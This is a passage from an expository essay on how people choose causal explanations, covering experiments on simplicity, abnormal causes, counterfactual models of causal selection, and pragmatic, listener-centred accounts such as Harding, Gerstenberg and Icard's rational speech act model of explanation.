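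The four-to-one figure measures the size of a bias, not the odds at which everyone switched. Even when the odds were ten to one against the single disease, 39% still chose it. On the fitted curve, the group would split evenly at about five to one. The calculation is also generous to the participants, because it assumes that an unbiased group would choose each explanation in proportion to its probability. If the alternative were twice as probable as the single disease, such a group would choose the single disease a third of the time, whereas people who always picked the more probable explanation would never choose it.

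After the slides, participants estimated how common each disease was. The one that causes both symptoms had appeared in 5 of 75 aliens, or just under 7%. When two diseases were twice as probable as one, people who had chosen two estimated 8% on average, and people who had chosen one estimated 19%. When two diseases were ten times as probable, the estimates were 10% and 29%, although that gap, considered alone, could be due to chance. There was no such gap for the other diseases, or at the odds where choosing one disease was reasonable. Lombrozo infers that people who settled on the simple explanation then misremembered its cause as more common than it was. This is plausible, but each group had only 27 people, who sorted themselves by their own choices, so the experiment cannot prove whether the choice or the wrong estimate came first. If she is right, a listener who accepts a simple but false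 explanation may also come to overestimate how common its cause is.

### An error, or a guess at missing probabilities

Participants had to multiply two proportions to see that two diseases were more probable, which partly excuses them for choosing one. In her last experiment, Lombrozo gave 24 people the result of this calculation, telling them that about 73 aliens had both diseases. The odds were three to two in favour of two diseases. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds earlier. She did not give the number to another 24 people, but asked them for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In this group, 46% still chose the single disease, which is not significantly below 61%. So the missing number seems to have mattered more than the wording of the question. When people had the number, most of the preference for simplicity disappeared,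 though the samples were small and 17% is four people.

Poor arithmetic does not account for the earlier choices. Of the participants who had the separate totals, 69% solved a similar multiplication problem on the next page, and they were about as likely as the others to have chosen the single disease. *Simplicity in Explanation* (Lombrozo and Rutstein, 2004) tested another possible reason, that perhaps people believe having one disease makes another less likely, which would justify choosing one. It compared diseases with books, about which people believe the opposite. Of 20 people, 80% thought that having one disease makes a similar disease less likely, and 80% thought that having read one book makes a similar book more likely. Yet 11 of 24 people chose the single cause in each version, whether the causes were diseases that cause symptoms or books that teach facts.

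Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, gave 233 American adults similar stories with no frequencies. Some participants rated the one-disease and two-disease explanations from 0 to 100 for probability, and others rated them for how satisfying they were. All participants also estimated the inputs to Bayes' theorem, giving the single disease a higher prior (33 against 23) and a higher likelihood of producing both symptoms (81 against 66). After the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the single disease still scored about 28 points higher for both probability and satisfaction. Another 233 people then read the same stories with priors and likelihoods supplied. The single disease's advantage in probability fell to 13 points, while its advantage in satisfaction was 24 points, not significantly lower than before.

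About half of the extra probability that people give to a simple explanation therefore seems to come from using simplicity in place of numbers they do not have. Their satisfaction with simple explanations has some other source, perhaps that one cause is easier to understand and remember than two. This supports Miller, because people seem to value simplicity for itself. It also weakens the case for using loveliness as a guide to truth, because the feeling of having a good explanation hardly weakened when people had better information.

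Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, describe a case where the preference is plainly an error. An antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the slow running, and a winding malfunction causes only the skipping. The researchers asked 291 people to compare misplaced plugs *and neither other fault* with the other two faults *and no misplaced plugs*. If each fault occurs independently in 20% of clocks, the priors are

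- plugs only: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%
- gears and winding only: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

If each fault occurs in 80% of clocks, the two figures swap, because a clock with only one fault is then unusual. Either combination always produces the problems, so the posterior odds are also four to one, for the single fault when faults are rare and against it when they are common. On a scale from −5 to 5, participants favoured the single fault by 1.8 points when faults were rare and still favoured it by 1.1 points when faults were common.

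The researchers attribute this to people counting the causes that are present and overlooking those that are absent. To test this, they told 302 people about three machines and asked which of them accounted for the power in use. When each machine was either on or off, people favoured a single machine by 2.5 points if machines were rarely on, but favoured a pair by only 0.9 points if machines were usually on. When "off" was replaced by a low-power mode that also used electricity, the two preferences were nearly equal in size, at 2.2 points for a single machine and 1.9 for a pair.

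The same oversight may affect the alien studies. The odds in the table do not specify whether Treda has any other disease. If participants took "Tritchet's syndrome" to mean that disease alone, then at the longest odds the two-disease explanation was about 290 times as probable, rather than ten times, and it is hard to argue that the 39% who rejected it were guessing sensibly.

Even so, the habit of ignoring absent causes usually does little harm. Someone who explains that Alice fetched a glass of water because she was thirsty does not add that Alice had no plants to water and no fire to put out. Most possible causes of most events are rare, and when causes are rare, one is more probable than two. The habit fails when causes are common, as they may well be in a large neural network, where many features can contribute to a single output. Its users would then tend to favour one-feature explanations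 too readily. An explainer can help by telling them how often the causes occur together, which worked better in Lombrozo's last experiment than asking people for the most likely explanation.

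## The case for citing the unusual cause

When a camper drops a lit match and a forest burns, people cite the match and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Probability can't explain this choice, because both causes certainly contributed, and neither can simplicity, because each is a single cause. A third group of writers finds that people tend to cite the contributing cause that departs from what usually happens or from what ought to happen, whereas Mill thought such choices capricious. Some writers in this group add that the habit is useful, which gives explainers a reason to follow it.

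### Abnormal conditions in law and psychology

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe how courts decide which of an accident's many conditions caused it. On their account, a cause is either a free and deliberate human act or something abnormal for the setting. Oxygen is a mere condition of most fires, but it is the cause if it leaks into a laboratory experiment meant to exclude it and a fire starts.

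In 1986 Hilton and Ben Slugoski turned this idea into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions focus model. In this model, people select a candidate as the cause if the event would not have happened without it and it is abnormal compared with some background of similar cases. Suppose a student falls asleep in a lecture. If everyone else stayed awake, she is unusual, and people look for a cause in her, such as a late night. If she stays awake in all her other courses, they look at the lecturer. If she usually stays awake in this course too, they look for something about that day. Like a foil, the comparison cases determine what counts as different.

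### Statistical and prescriptive norms

In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) distinguish two meanings of "abnormal". A sunny winter in Oregon violates a statistical norm because it seldom happens. Police who deny a suspect her rights violate a prescriptive norm because they ought not to do it, however often it happens. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws, office policies, and the way the parts of a machine or an animal are supposed to work.

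In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested how a prescriptive norm affects causal judgments, using a story about pens. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) reports average ratings of 5.2 for the statement about the professor and 2.8 for the one about the assistant.

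Both acts were common and contributed equally to the shortage, so the rule seems to have made the difference. Later experiments support this. People are less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem when professors are also allowed to take pens. In another version, assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors are not allowed to but always do. Participants still tended to cite the professor. Other researchers found that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagree about what those who perform them have caused. Since the two kinds of norm have similar effects, Icard and colleagues treat normality as a single scale that combines them, though they leave open how people combine them.

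### Unusual causes as places to intervene

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that singling out a cause helps people decide what to change. Someone who knows how every event in a story depends on the others can predict what would happen if any of them changed, but she still has to decide which one to change. A student who failed a test would have avoided the grade if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first possibility helps her decide what to do differently.

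They explain the pattern in two steps. First, when something abnormal happens, people readily imagine something more normal in its place, but they seldom do the reverse. Kahneman and Tversky found this with the story of Mr Jones. Some participants read that he had left work early, and others that he had taken an unusual route home. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "If only", each group tended to undo whatever was unusual in its own version. Second, people consider whether the outcome would have changed if the more normal thing had happened, and if so, they call the abnormal event a cause.

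Hitchcock and Knobe argue that a cause that violates a norm is usually a good target for intervention, for a different reason with each kind of norm. In their first case, a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer hates the word "and". Changing the reviewer or removing the word would have prevented the rejection, but only changing the reviewer is likely to help with the next paper. In the pen story, stopping the professor corrects a wrong, while stopping the assistant inconveniences someone who did nothing wrong. In the third case, Lauren is supposed to oil a factory machine and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and the machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but her own work might have suffered, and the two would have had to coordinate. Participants rated Lauren as a cause at 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Jane at 0.37.

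The argument is strongest for prescriptive norms, where changing the other factor has a drawback of its own. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that the unusual cause will not always be the best one to change.

### When either cause is enough

In the pen story, the problem arose only because two people took pens. This is a conjunctive structure, in which the outcome requires both causes. In a disjunctive structure, where either cause is enough, the preference reverses and people favor the usual cause.

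The clearest demonstration comes from *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* (Gerstenberg and Icard, 2020), which used animations of colliding balls. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) describes the set-up. Two balls roll towards a third, which is at rest in front of a gate. Each rolling ball first has to get past a blocker. One blocker lets a ball through 20% of the time and the other 80%. For some participants, both balls had to arrive to push the third through the gate, while for others one was enough. Participants watched ten clips to learn how often each blocker let a ball pass. They then saw a clip in which both balls got past and the third went through the gate, and they chose which ball explained it.

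Participants chose the improbable ball as the cause when the outcome needed both balls, but the probable one when either ball was enough. The second result conflicts with the uniform preference for abnormal causes that writers since Hart and Honoré had assumed. An explainer who always cites the rarest contributing event will sometimes cite the one that people consider the lesser cause.

### The counterfactual effect size model

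*Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) suggests that why people single out a cause affects whether its normality should matter. It contrasts Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal with the idea that people look for relationships they can rely on in other circumstances. That idea predicts that people will prefer causes that work in many different circumstances, but gives no obvious reason to favour abnormal ones.

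Quillien, in *When do we think that X caused Y?* (2020), offers a reason. He starts from the same idea, that people want causes that would lead to the outcome in many other circumstances, and turns it into a calculation:

1. Imagine many ways the situation could have gone, each as often as it is likely to occur.
2. In each one, change the candidate cause, leave the other background conditions alone, and note how much the outcome changes.
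3. Average the results, then multiply by the standard deviation of the cause divided by that of the outcome.

The last step makes the score an effect size, like the ones scientists use to compare experiments whose results are measured in different units. When nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, the score equals the correlation between them across the imagined cases.

The balls show how this works. Take 100 imagined rounds in which the balls pass independently, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Both get past in 16 rounds, only the probable ball in 64, only the improbable ball in 4, and neither in 16. If the outcome needs both, the improbable ball makes a difference whenever the probable one gets past, which is in 80 rounds. The probable ball makes a difference in only 20. Each ball has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the outcome has one of about 0.367, so the scores are

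- improbable ball: 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.367 ≈ 0.87
- probable ball: 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.367 ≈ 0.22

If either ball is enough, each makes a difference only when the other fails. The improbable ball then makes a difference in 20 rounds and the probable one in 80, so the two scores swap. The calculation has no rule favouring abnormal events. The preference for them and its reversal follow from how often each cause would have made a difference.

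The argument about intervention favors the unusual cause only in some causal structures and for some aims. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the outcome needs both balls and somebody wants to bring it about more often. Making sure that the improbable ball gets past raises the success rate from 16% to 80%, while doing the same for the probable ball raises it only to 20%. If she wants to prevent the outcome, blocking either ball works every time, and her only reason to choose the improbable one is that she would have to stop it in 20 rounds out of 100 instead of 80. When either ball is enough, making sure that either one gets past guarantees the outcome, but blocking the probable ball cuts the rate from 84% to 20%, while blocking the improbable one cuts it only to 80%.

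Quillien's first version largely ignores what actually happened. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, Billy's throw still receives a positive score, because in some imagined cases his rock would have decided the matter. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (2024), treat cases like Billy's as a separate, earlier problem of deciding which events contributed at all. But they do change how the model imagines alternatives, so that these stay closer to the actual event. For each background condition, the model copies what really happened with probability *s*, and otherwise draws afresh from the usual odds. An event X that did happen therefore turns up in the imagined cases with probability

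s + (1 − s) × P(X)

A value of 0.73 for *s* fitted their experiments best. With that value, in the clip where both balls get past, the improbable ball passes in about 78% of the imagined rounds and the probable one in about 95%. The model still ranks the improbable ball higher as a cause when the outcome needs both balls, and the probable one higher when either is enough.

Quillien and Lucas tested this addition with a game of chance. Three urns each hold 20 balls, some coloured and the rest black. The first urn has 1 coloured ball, the second has 10 and the third has 19. A player draws one ball from each urn and wins with at least two coloured balls. Some participants saw a player draw three coloured balls. They rated the draw from the second urn highest as a cause of the win, at 6.5 out of 9, against 5.5 for the first urn and 5.1 for the third. This makes sense because in most of the likely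 alternatives, the first urn gives a black ball and the third a coloured one, so the second urn decides the game. Other participants saw a player draw a black ball from the third urn and win with coloured balls from the other two. They rated the draw from the first urn highest, at 7.7, against 6.4 for the second.

The rules and the odds were the same for both groups, so people must have taken account of what the player actually drew. The full model's predictions correlated with the five average ratings at 0.99, compared with 0.25 for the version that uses only the prior odds. A high correlation is easier to get with only five points, but the change in which urn ranked first is hard to explain unless people paid some attention to the actual draw.

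Another experiment used a game like pinball. A top flipper sends the ball to the right, and a second flipper sends it into a winning bucket. The ball never touches a third flipper on the left. Participants rated the top flipper as a cause at 7.1 out of 9 when the left flipper pointed away from a bucket, and at just under 5 when it pointed towards one. The rating was lower because the player would then have won even if the ball had gone left. The ball's path was the same in both cases, so the difference supports the view that people judge causes by imagining alternatives.

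### Necessity and sufficiency

The main rival is the necessity-sufficiency model of Icard and colleagues. They suppose that people ask two questions. One is whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause, given everything else that happened (necessity). The other is whether the cause would still have produced the outcome if the background had been somewhat different (sufficiency). When people imagine the cause being absent they check its necessity, and when they imagine it present they check its sufficiency. For a cause C, the strength is

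P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Here P(C) is the probability of imagining C, which is higher when C is more common and when it conforms more closely to what people ought to do. Suppose the outcome needs both balls. Each was necessary, so each scores 1 for necessity. The improbable ball's sufficiency is 0.8, the chance that the other ball gets past, so its strength is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If either ball is enough, neither was necessary and both are fully sufficient, so each ball's strength is its own probability.

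| Model | Outcome needs both: improbable / probable ball | Either is enough: improbable / probable ball |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size, prior odds only | 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.87 |
| Effect size, *s* = 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.45 |
| Necessity-sufficiency, prior odds only | 0.96 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.80 |

Both models therefore predict the results with the balls. They also make the same prediction about how one cause affects people's judgments of another. In an experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice beats a target. He rolls a 12 and the coin lands heads. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed a 12 than when a total of 3 would have been enough.

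The models make different predictions when either success is enough. The necessity-sufficiency model gives the coin the same strength whatever the odds on the dice, while the effect size model gives it more strength when the dice were unlikely to succeed. The first study of such a case found no difference. A later and more sensitive study did, but Quillien admits that the effect was weak and came mostly from cases in which one success was certain.

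Quillien and Lucas looked for cases that would better separate the models. In one game, a player draws from four urns and needs three coloured balls. The chance of a coloured ball is 10% in two urns and 90% in the other two. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity-sufficiency model then predicts higher ratings for the probable draws, but the 37 participants rated the improbable ones higher, by 6.5 to 5.4 out of 9. The same model wrongly selects the urn with 19 coloured balls in the three-urn game. In another game, however, it matched the average ratings better than the effect size model, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80, and the two fitted individual ratings about equally well. Icard and colleagues also offered their definitions of necessity and sufficiency only as suggestions, so the model might fit the results better with different definitions.

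The necessity-sufficiency model has had some success with new predictions. When an outcome needs two people's actions, the model implies that breaking a rule should raise one person's causal rating more if the other person also breaks one. A team that included Knobe and Icard tested this and another prediction on 1,008 people and found support for both. With the probabilities used for the balls, the full effect size model implies the same thing, so this result does not decide between the two models.

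### Blame, and matching causes to effects

Some psychologists doubt that normality affects how people understand causes. Mark Alicke defends the blame account, on which people disapprove of Professor Smith and then rate him as more of a cause to justify blaming him. A related suggestion is that participants hear "Who caused the problem?" as a question about who is responsible for it.

In a study of 3,422 people, Hitchcock and Knobe tested violations that nobody would blame. In one story, a hospital gives a patient a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign. The doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision as a cause of the recovery at 3.9 out of 7 and the pharmacist's at 2.5. A defender of the blame account could reply that people were giving the doctor credit, and that 3.9 is slightly below the middle of the scale. The other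 story is stronger evidence against the blame account. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery together, and only the black one is supposed to touch it. The red wire scored 4.9 and the black wire 2.7, although nobody blames a wire. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had philosophy doctorates showed the same pattern in both stories.

The experiment with the balls is also evidence against the blame account, since it involved no people. But it tested only statistical norms, so blame might still explain the effect of prescriptive ones. The best evidence against that possibility is a case in which the preference reverses. Quillien and Lucas describe an example from Icard and colleagues' work, in which a computer has a fault that deletes emails if anyone logs in. Two employees log in at the same moment, one with permission and one without. People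 rate the employee who had permission as more of a cause, whereas a wish to blame the rule-breaker would produce the opposite result. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (2021) adds that norms also influence judgments about outcomes that have not happened yet, when there is no harm to blame on anyone. Blame may still exaggerate some ratings, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

Another proposal is that people match causes to effects, citing abnormal causes for abnormal effects and normal causes for normal ones. This fits the results for the balls well. The third ball goes through the gate 16% of the time when it needs both of the others, and 84% of the time when either is enough, so people should cite the improbable ball in the first case and the probable ball in the second. Matching also fits the first result from the three urns, where the chance of winning was 50% and people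 chose the urn with a 50% chance of a coloured ball. But when the player drew a black ball from the third urn, people chose the urn with a 5% chance, even though the chance of winning was still 50%. Quillien and Lucas did not set out to test the matching account, but their result is a problem for any version based only on prior odds.

### Where the models fail

Most of these experiments used two or three independent causes and fixed rules. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to everyday causes, teaching 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. Each hormone can also be absent despite its cause, or present without it. The students then made 56 judgments each, some about why D was present or absent in a particular mouse and others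 about what would have been likely if one of its hormones had been different.

The researchers compared Quillien and Lucas's model with three others. Two were new and replaced *s* with the assumption that people start from what happened and imagine only a few alternatives. The third ignored what had happened in the particular mouse. Quillien and Lucas's model and one of the two new ones performed best, with nearly equal results. Their predictions correlated with the average causal ratings at about 0.95, but for individual students the correlation averaged only 0.73.

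The two best models also got some of the averages wrong. When a mouse had all four hormones, they underestimated how strongly students would cite A, B and C as causes of D, especially A, which affects D only through B. When a mouse had only B, they overestimated how strongly students would attribute the absence of D to the absence of C. They also mispredicted students' answers about how likely D would have been without C in mice that had C but not B. The predictions included the possibility that B would then have been present and produced D, but the students seem to have assumed that B would stay absent.

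All four models used the effect size measure to rate causes, so the errors could lie in that measure or in how the models generate alternatives. Rehder and colleagues did not test the necessity-sufficiency, blame or matching accounts. They found that the students differed widely in how much weight they gave to what had actually happened. The median *s* was 0.26, far below the 0.73 that fitted the games of chance. The model that ignored the particular mouse was the best fit for about a fifth of the students. An explainer who relies on the average pattern could therefore cite a cause that her listener would not have chosen.

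## The case for telling listeners what they lack

A forest ranger who already knows that a camper dropped a lit match learns nothing from hearing about it. If she asks why the fire spread so far, she may need to hear that it had not rained for six weeks, even if dry summers are normal there. Some writers conclude that explainers should supply whatever information the listener lacks. They think the unusual cause is often worth citing, mainly because listeners can fill in the normal ones themselves.

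Hilton's conversational model is one version of this view. Someone who asks why an event happened is puzzled, and an explanation resolves the puzzle by closing a gap in her knowledge. Listeners with different gaps need different answers, even if they ask the question in the same words.

### Grice's maxims

Hilton took his requirements for a good answer from Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation usually cooperate towards some shared purpose. Grice sorted the rules they follow into four maxims:

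- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so they also learn from what a speaker leaves out. If someone asks a dinner guest what he thought of the food and he says it was certainly healthy, the listener can infer that he didn't enjoy it. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

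An explanation can break one maxim while keeping the others. An engineer who blames the O-rings for the loss of Challenger is right, but she breaks the maxim of manner if her listener doesn't know that O-rings are rubber seals. Hilton gives the example of Justin, who wonders why Laura was cool towards him on a date. She is cool towards everyone, and other women warm to Justin, so he concludes that the cause is something about Laura. He is probably right, but he still doesn't know whether she is shy or tough, which he needs to know if he hopes to win her over.

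The maxim of quantity implies that speakers should leave out what their listeners already know. Hilton and a colleague tested this with explanations of why John stopped to eat at a restaurant. Participants found "John was hungry" more informative and relevant than "John had money in his pocket". When they already knew that he was hungry, they found the explanation about money more informative and relevant than they had before. John's visit depended on the money in both cases, and only the participants' knowledge had changed.

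### How the question selects the cause

Germund Hesslow went further and argued that people select questions rather than causes, and that once the question is clear, the relevant answer follows. If so, some apparent biases in explanation may come from people answering different questions. Students who explain why they chose chemistry tend to cite something about the subject, but when they explain a roommate's choice, they tend to cite something about the roommate. Hilton reports that the psychologist Ann McGill greatly reduced this difference by asking "Why did *you in particular* choose chemistry?" The added words led students to compare themselves with other people, rather than chemistry with other subjects.

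The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought that context determines even what counts as a relevant answer. In an example he took from Norwood Russell Hanson, four people explain a death on the road. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that explanations share no single relation to the facts, except that each relates to them in the way its context makes relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, without some limit on relevance, anything could explain anything.

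Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, limit the possible answers by requiring them to cite a cause. All four speakers then describe parts of one causal history, choosing different parts because they have different audiences. The physician is presumably writing for an autopsy report, and the carriage-builder is talking to people who will design the next carriage. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, she would be wrong to talk about internal injuries, whatever her profession. David Lewis could accept all of this, since he also thought that people who cite different causes of a crash may agree about its history. But he saw the choice of which cause to cite as an ordinary matter of conversation, while Harding and colleagues think it is what makes one explanation better than another.

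### One assault, different listeners

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, tested whether people take account of what a listener knows. Participants read a report about George, whom the police had charged with assault after a school fight. It described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then told a partner, played by a researcher, why George had done it. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George, others that the partner knew about the circumstances, and others that the partner knew about neither.

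The participants adapted their explanations to the partner, tending to pick a single unusual factor that they thought the partner hadn't heard about. They would therefore mention the circumstances to a partner who knew about George, and vice versa. A rule based only on the event, such as "cite the most probable cause" or "cite the most unusual cause", would have given every partner the same explanation.

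People also adjust to what a listener is interested in. In an experiment reported in *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher to some as a social scientist and to others as a personality psychologist. The students chose causes to fit the researcher's interests. This supports the conversational view, but it also means that psychologists who ask people to explain things may partly be measuring what participants think a psychologist wants to hear.

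Both experiments told participants about the listener, which made the adjustment easy. They show that people can use such information, but not that they would seek it out or guess it correctly. They also measured what people said, not whether a listener understood the event better.

### The cost of irrelevant detail

If an explainer isn't sure what a listener lacks, telling him everything to be safe may weaken the effect of the facts that matter. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted the grade average of a student named David. Some learned only that he studied for 3 hours a week, and others only that he studied for 31. Two more groups got the same figures along with irrelevant facts about him. The irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme. People expected better grades from the David who studied for 3 hours and worse grades from the one who studied for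 31. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

Tetlock and Boettger proposed that people assumed the extra facts were there for a reason. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that a random process had picked the facts from David's history, and the effect disappeared. People can evidently ignore irrelevant facts, but they don't expect to have to when a cooperative speaker has chosen what to tell them.

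This finding weakens a defence offered by followers of Lewis, that an explainer can mention any true part of the causal history and add more on request. A true but irrelevant detail can make the important cause look less important. But the participants were predicting grades rather than judging explanations, so it is still a guess that extra causes would dilute an explanation in the same way.

### Explanations that lower surprise

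In 1980 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a way to define what a listener lacks. People ask for explanations of facts that surprise them, which he took to mean facts to which they had given a low probability. To explain a fact is to supply information that would have made it less surprising had the listener known it beforehand. For a fact E and a piece of information C, the test is whether

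P(E | C) > P(E)

where both probabilities are the listener's from before he learned E.

Harding and colleagues adapt one of Gärdenfors's examples. Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and Bob asks why. "I was just in Rome!" she says. Suppose that she tans if she spends time in sunny Rome or visits a tanning salon. Before he saw her, Bob thought there was a 20% chance that she was in Rome, a 50% chance that Rome was sunny and a 10% chance that she had visited a salon, and he treated the three as independent. He would then have put the probability of a tan at 19%, but at 55% if he had known that she was in Rome, so her answer passes the test.

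The test also gives sensible results when Bob starts with different knowledge. If he knew that it had rained in Rome all week, hearing about the trip would leave the probability of a tan at 10%, and her answer would explain nothing. If he already knew that she was in Rome, the probability would have been 55% before she spoke, and repeating the fact would not change it.

But information can lower surprise without explaining anything. Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. A listener who knows what the pills do, but isn't sure whether men can get pregnant, will be less surprised after hearing about the pills, even though they aren't the reason the man didn't become pregnant.

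### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept Gärdenfors's focus on the listener and added causation. They represent what he knows by an epistemic state, the set of situations he still considers possible. Each situation specifies how the relevant events depend on one another and which of them occurred. An event counts as an explanation of a fact, relative to that state, if it meets four conditions:

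1. The listener is certain of the fact.
2. In every situation he considers possible in which the event occurred, it was an actual cause of the fact.
3. The explanation has no superfluous parts, so nothing smaller would meet the second condition.
4. He does not already know that the event occurred.

An actual cause is one that contributed to the fact being explained. The usual test is whether the fact would still hold without the cause. This fails if Alice got enough sun in Rome to tan and also went to a tanning salon, because either alone would have tanned her. Halpern and Pearl count both as actual causes because each would have made the difference without the other.

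The second condition is strict enough to rule out "I was in Rome" as a full explanation, because Bob considers it possible that Alice was in Rome while it rained and got her tan from a salon. "I was in Rome and it was sunny" does qualify. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow partial explanations, which they grade by the probability that the cited event was a cause if it occurred. With the numbers above, "I was in Rome" scores 91%.

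Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard point out in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter paper on their model, that an explanation can get a perfect score on this measure however improbable it is. For instance, a visit to the salon always causes a tan, so it scores 100%, ahead of Rome, even if Alice almost never goes. They think the measure fails because it leaves out the speaker, who knows what happened, and the listener's reasons for asking.

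### A speaker, a listener and a decision

Harding and colleagues add both by adapting the rational speech act framework, a mathematical version of Grice's ideas that linguists and psychologists use to study ordinary conversation. They assume that the listener will eventually choose among some actions, and that his reward will depend on his choice and the true situation. The model has three parts.

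A *literal listener* takes the answer at face value. When he hears "because C", he drops every situation in which C was not an actual cause and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

P_literal(situation | answer) ∝ prior(situation) if the answer is true there, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". This is how "I was in Rome" tells Bob about the weather as well. Five situations fit the tan:

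| Situation | Before Alice answers | After "I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| In sunny Rome, no salon | 47% | 90% |
| In sunny Rome, and a salon | 5% | 10% |
| In Rome without sun, and a salon | 5% | 0% |
| Not in Rome, which was sunny, and a salon | 21% | 0% |
| Not in Rome, which had no sun, and a salon | 21% | 0% |

The trip could have caused the tan only if Rome was sunny, so Bob can now be certain that it was. The probability that Alice visited a salon falls from 53% to 10%, although she mentioned neither the weather nor a salon.

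A *speaker* who knows the true situation considers each answer she could give. She works out what the literal listener would do after hearing it and what reward he would get. She then subtracts the cost of the answer, such as the effort of saying it or understanding it, and favours the answer with the best result:

P_speaker(answer | situation) ∝ exp(β × [listener's expected reward − cost])

She nearly always chooses the best answer when β is high, but often doesn't when it is low. The listener chooses his action by the same kind of rule, with his own β.

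A *pragmatic listener* knows that the speaker reasons this way. He asks in which situations she would have chosen these words:

P_pragmatic(situation | answer) ∝ prior(situation) × P_speaker(answer | situation)

The goodness of an explanation is the pragmatic listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus his expected reward with no answer. Both are calculated for the situation that is actually true. Goodness is negative when the explanation leaves him with a lower expected reward than no answer would.

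### The thatched roof

Harding and colleagues apply this to a house with a thatched roof that catches fire during a drought. Bob lives nearby and asks Alice why it burned. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start, and he gives equal probability to four possibilities: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In fact, a fire needs both. Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise.

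Alice can cite the roof or the drought. Both answers are true, and each eliminates one of the four possibilities, raising the probability of the correct one from a quarter to a third. But they don't help Bob equally. The table shows the results if Alice always gives the more useful answer and Bob's β is 1, which means that he leans towards the better option without always taking it.

| Alice's answer | Bob replaces the roof (literal) | Bob replaces the roof (pragmatic) | Goodness |
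|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| "The roof was thatched" | 73% | 73% | +0.11 |
| "There was a drought" | 58% | 27% | −0.35 |

Even a literal Bob does slightly worse after hearing about the drought than he would with no answer, because the answer rules out the possibility that only thatch matters. A pragmatic Bob does much worse. Alice has named a real cause of the fire, but he reasons that she would have mentioned the roof if thatch were dangerous, so he wrongly concludes that thatch is safe and usually keeps it.

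The better answer helps Bob only because he doesn't always choose the option with the higher expected reward. Before Alice says anything, he thinks thatch is three times as likely to matter as not, so if he did always choose that way, he would replace the roof anyway and gain nothing from hearing about thatch. The example supports the claim that two equally informative answers can differ in usefulness, but with these numbers the better answer is only modestly more useful.

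### Causes the listener already knows

Bob already knew that the house had a thatched roof, so Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition would rule out the best answer. They could reply that he learns from that answer that thatch helps to cause fires. But Harding and colleagues doubt that the other conditions would add much on this reading, and they think a preference for new information should follow from a theory rather than be one of its assumptions.

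In their model it does follow. Suppose Alice thinks Bob may be deciding whether to replace his roof or whether to move away from the drought. If he knows nothing about what causes fires, hearing about the roof or the drought is equally useful on average. If he already knows that drought causes fires, hearing it again won't help him decide whether to move, but hearing about the roof can still help him decide whether to replace it, so Alice should cite the roof, the cause he doesn't know.

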